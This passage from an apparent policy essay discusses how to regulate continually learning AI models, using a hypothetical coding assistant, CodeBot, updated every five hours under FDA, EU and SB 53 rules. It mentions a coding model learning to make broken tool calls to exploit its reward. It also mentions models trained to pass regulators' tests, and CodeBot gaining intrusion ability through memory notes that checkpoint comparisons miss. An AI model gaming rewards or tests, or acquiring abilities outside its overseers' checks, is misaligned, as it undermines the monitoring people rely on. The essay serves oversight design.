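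The idea suits continual learning because, for a product like Cursor's Composer, release is a step within training. A safety case for CodeBot would have to show that any checkpoint the process is likely to produce, and the gate is likely to pass, will be safe enough. Test results from one checkpoint would not be sufficient. The case would depend on assumptions about where the data comes from, what the reward encourages, how much one update can change the model and how reliably the gate catches faults.

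The assumptions in a safety case can fail during the run. Cursor had to change Composer's reward after the model learned to make broken tool calls, and a safety case based on the old reward would have needed revision that day. The case would also have to account for the number of releases, since each one is another chance for error. A gate that misses a particular fault one time in five may be acceptable for two releases a year, but it is a poor basis for a safety case covering 1,752 releases a year.

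### Limits, logs and continuous certification

Barez proposes several rules designed for learning systems, and acknowledges in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post that none is fully developed.

The FDA's intensive care example shows that a legal drift limit can work when one number matters most. A general assistant has hundreds of relevant behaviours, with no agreed list of them. A regulator could start by limiting drift in a few dangerous ones, such as help with malware, and leave verbal habits to the developer. It would need its own test questions, kept secret from the developer, because a legal limit creates a strong incentive to train the model for the test.

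Logs of what the model learned would be easier to require. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of a course on AI systems that process personal data, advises anyone who automates retraining to record what changed and how the tests went, and to be able to restore an earlier version. Such records would not prevent an accident, but they would help investigators decide whether the original training or a later update caused it. They would also raise the same privacy problems as provenance records.

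Barez's third idea is to require systems to keep safety behaviour in a stable component and learning in a changeable one. The evidence on refusals and adapters does not yet support making this a legal requirement. A regulator could more realistically restrict where a product learns, for example by forbidding unsupervised changes to the weights but allowing text notes that inspectors can read. Users would lose some of the benefits of learning.

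The most ambitious proposal is continuous certification, in which regulators watch the model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. Certification would have to cover the update process, with automated results going to the regulator and a power to stop learning when they cross a limit, because regulators could not examine every checkpoint. At about 146 checkpoints a month and one working day for each, a single product would occupy seven full-time examiners, and each report would be four or five checkpoints out of date when it was ready.

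Barez also wants evaluators to report how long their results remain valid. Experiments don't yet provide a basis for calculating that period, but a regulator could set one by convention, such as by requiring a full evaluation every 30 days. This rule would be crude, but everyone would know when the next evaluation was due.

### Changes outside the model

Rules for models can miss changes to a system that don't alter its weights. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system can gain abilities through more computing power while the model runs, better tools and surrounding software, and access to restricted material such as classified data. One of the paper's examples is Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a language model a debugger and a code browser and found a previously unknown security flaw.

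They discuss continual learning only briefly, as an improvement that may become important, but their argument applies to CodeBot's memory store. If CodeBot collects a thousand notes on breaking into computers, its weights stay the same as in the approved version, so comparing checkpoints would show no change. The EU's high-risk rules handle this case better because they apply to the whole system, including the notes, while the EU's general-purpose rules and SB 53 apply to the model.

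Goemans and colleagues suggest adding other layers of regulation. Regulators could require companies that build products around a model to test those products. They could also set rules for what agents may access, ask cloud providers to look for misuse, or examine how a developer is organised and makes decisions about risk. The last option, entity governance, seems to suit continual learning best, because a company's procedures stay in place while its model changes. But it can turn into form-filling, favour established companies that can afford the paperwork, and do little about open models that anyone can modify.

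One objection is that the base model still limits what any surrounding software can achieve, so it remains the best place to intervene. The paper accepts that rules for models are necessary and argues only that other rules are needed alongside them. Nine of its 11 authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if the businesses that build on its models took on more of the responsibility, but the point about notes and tools holds regardless.

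### A coding model updated every five hours

Suppose CodeBot's developer builds on another company's open model and releases a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor does. The table shows what each rule would require.

| Rule | When it applies to CodeBot | What one update requires |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Never, unless CodeBot becomes a medical device | A change named in the plan, tests against the original and latest versions, and information for users |
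| EU high-risk rules | From December 2027, if the developer sells it for a listed use such as ranking job applicants | Nothing new if the developer planned the change; a new assessment if it did not and the change affects compliance |
| EU general-purpose rules | Once the developer's changes exceed a third of the original computing power | Up-to-date documentation, but no approval |
| SB 53 | If total training exceeds 10²⁶ operations | A new report only if the change is substantial under the developer's own test |
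| Voluntary frameworks | If the developer has adopted one | New tests when the framework's trigger is met |

For most coding assistants, then, no authority has to approve an update, and none has to approve the process that produces it.

The developer could write its own plan based on the FDA's advice. The plan would allow CodeBot to learn new libraries and each team's conventions, but not to become better at attacking computers. The gate's tests would compare every checkpoint with both the previous checkpoint and the reference checkpoint. If CodeBot obeyed more than 2% of harmful requests, learning would stop and the developer would restore an earlier state, including the memory store. Some of the FDA's advice would need adapting. For example, users wouldn't read 1,752 sets of release notes a year, so they might instead get a monthly summary and an immediate notice of any change that affects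 security.

Suppose that CodeBot learns from security researchers, as in Barez's scenario, and becomes much better at finding ways into other people's systems. Under the plan, learning stops as soon as the tests detect this. The developer may have to publish a new report under SB 53, depending on the test it chose, and would need new documentation under the EU's general-purpose rules if it counts as a provider. In each case, someone first has to measure the new ability, which a gate that tests only whether CodeBot writes good code will not do.
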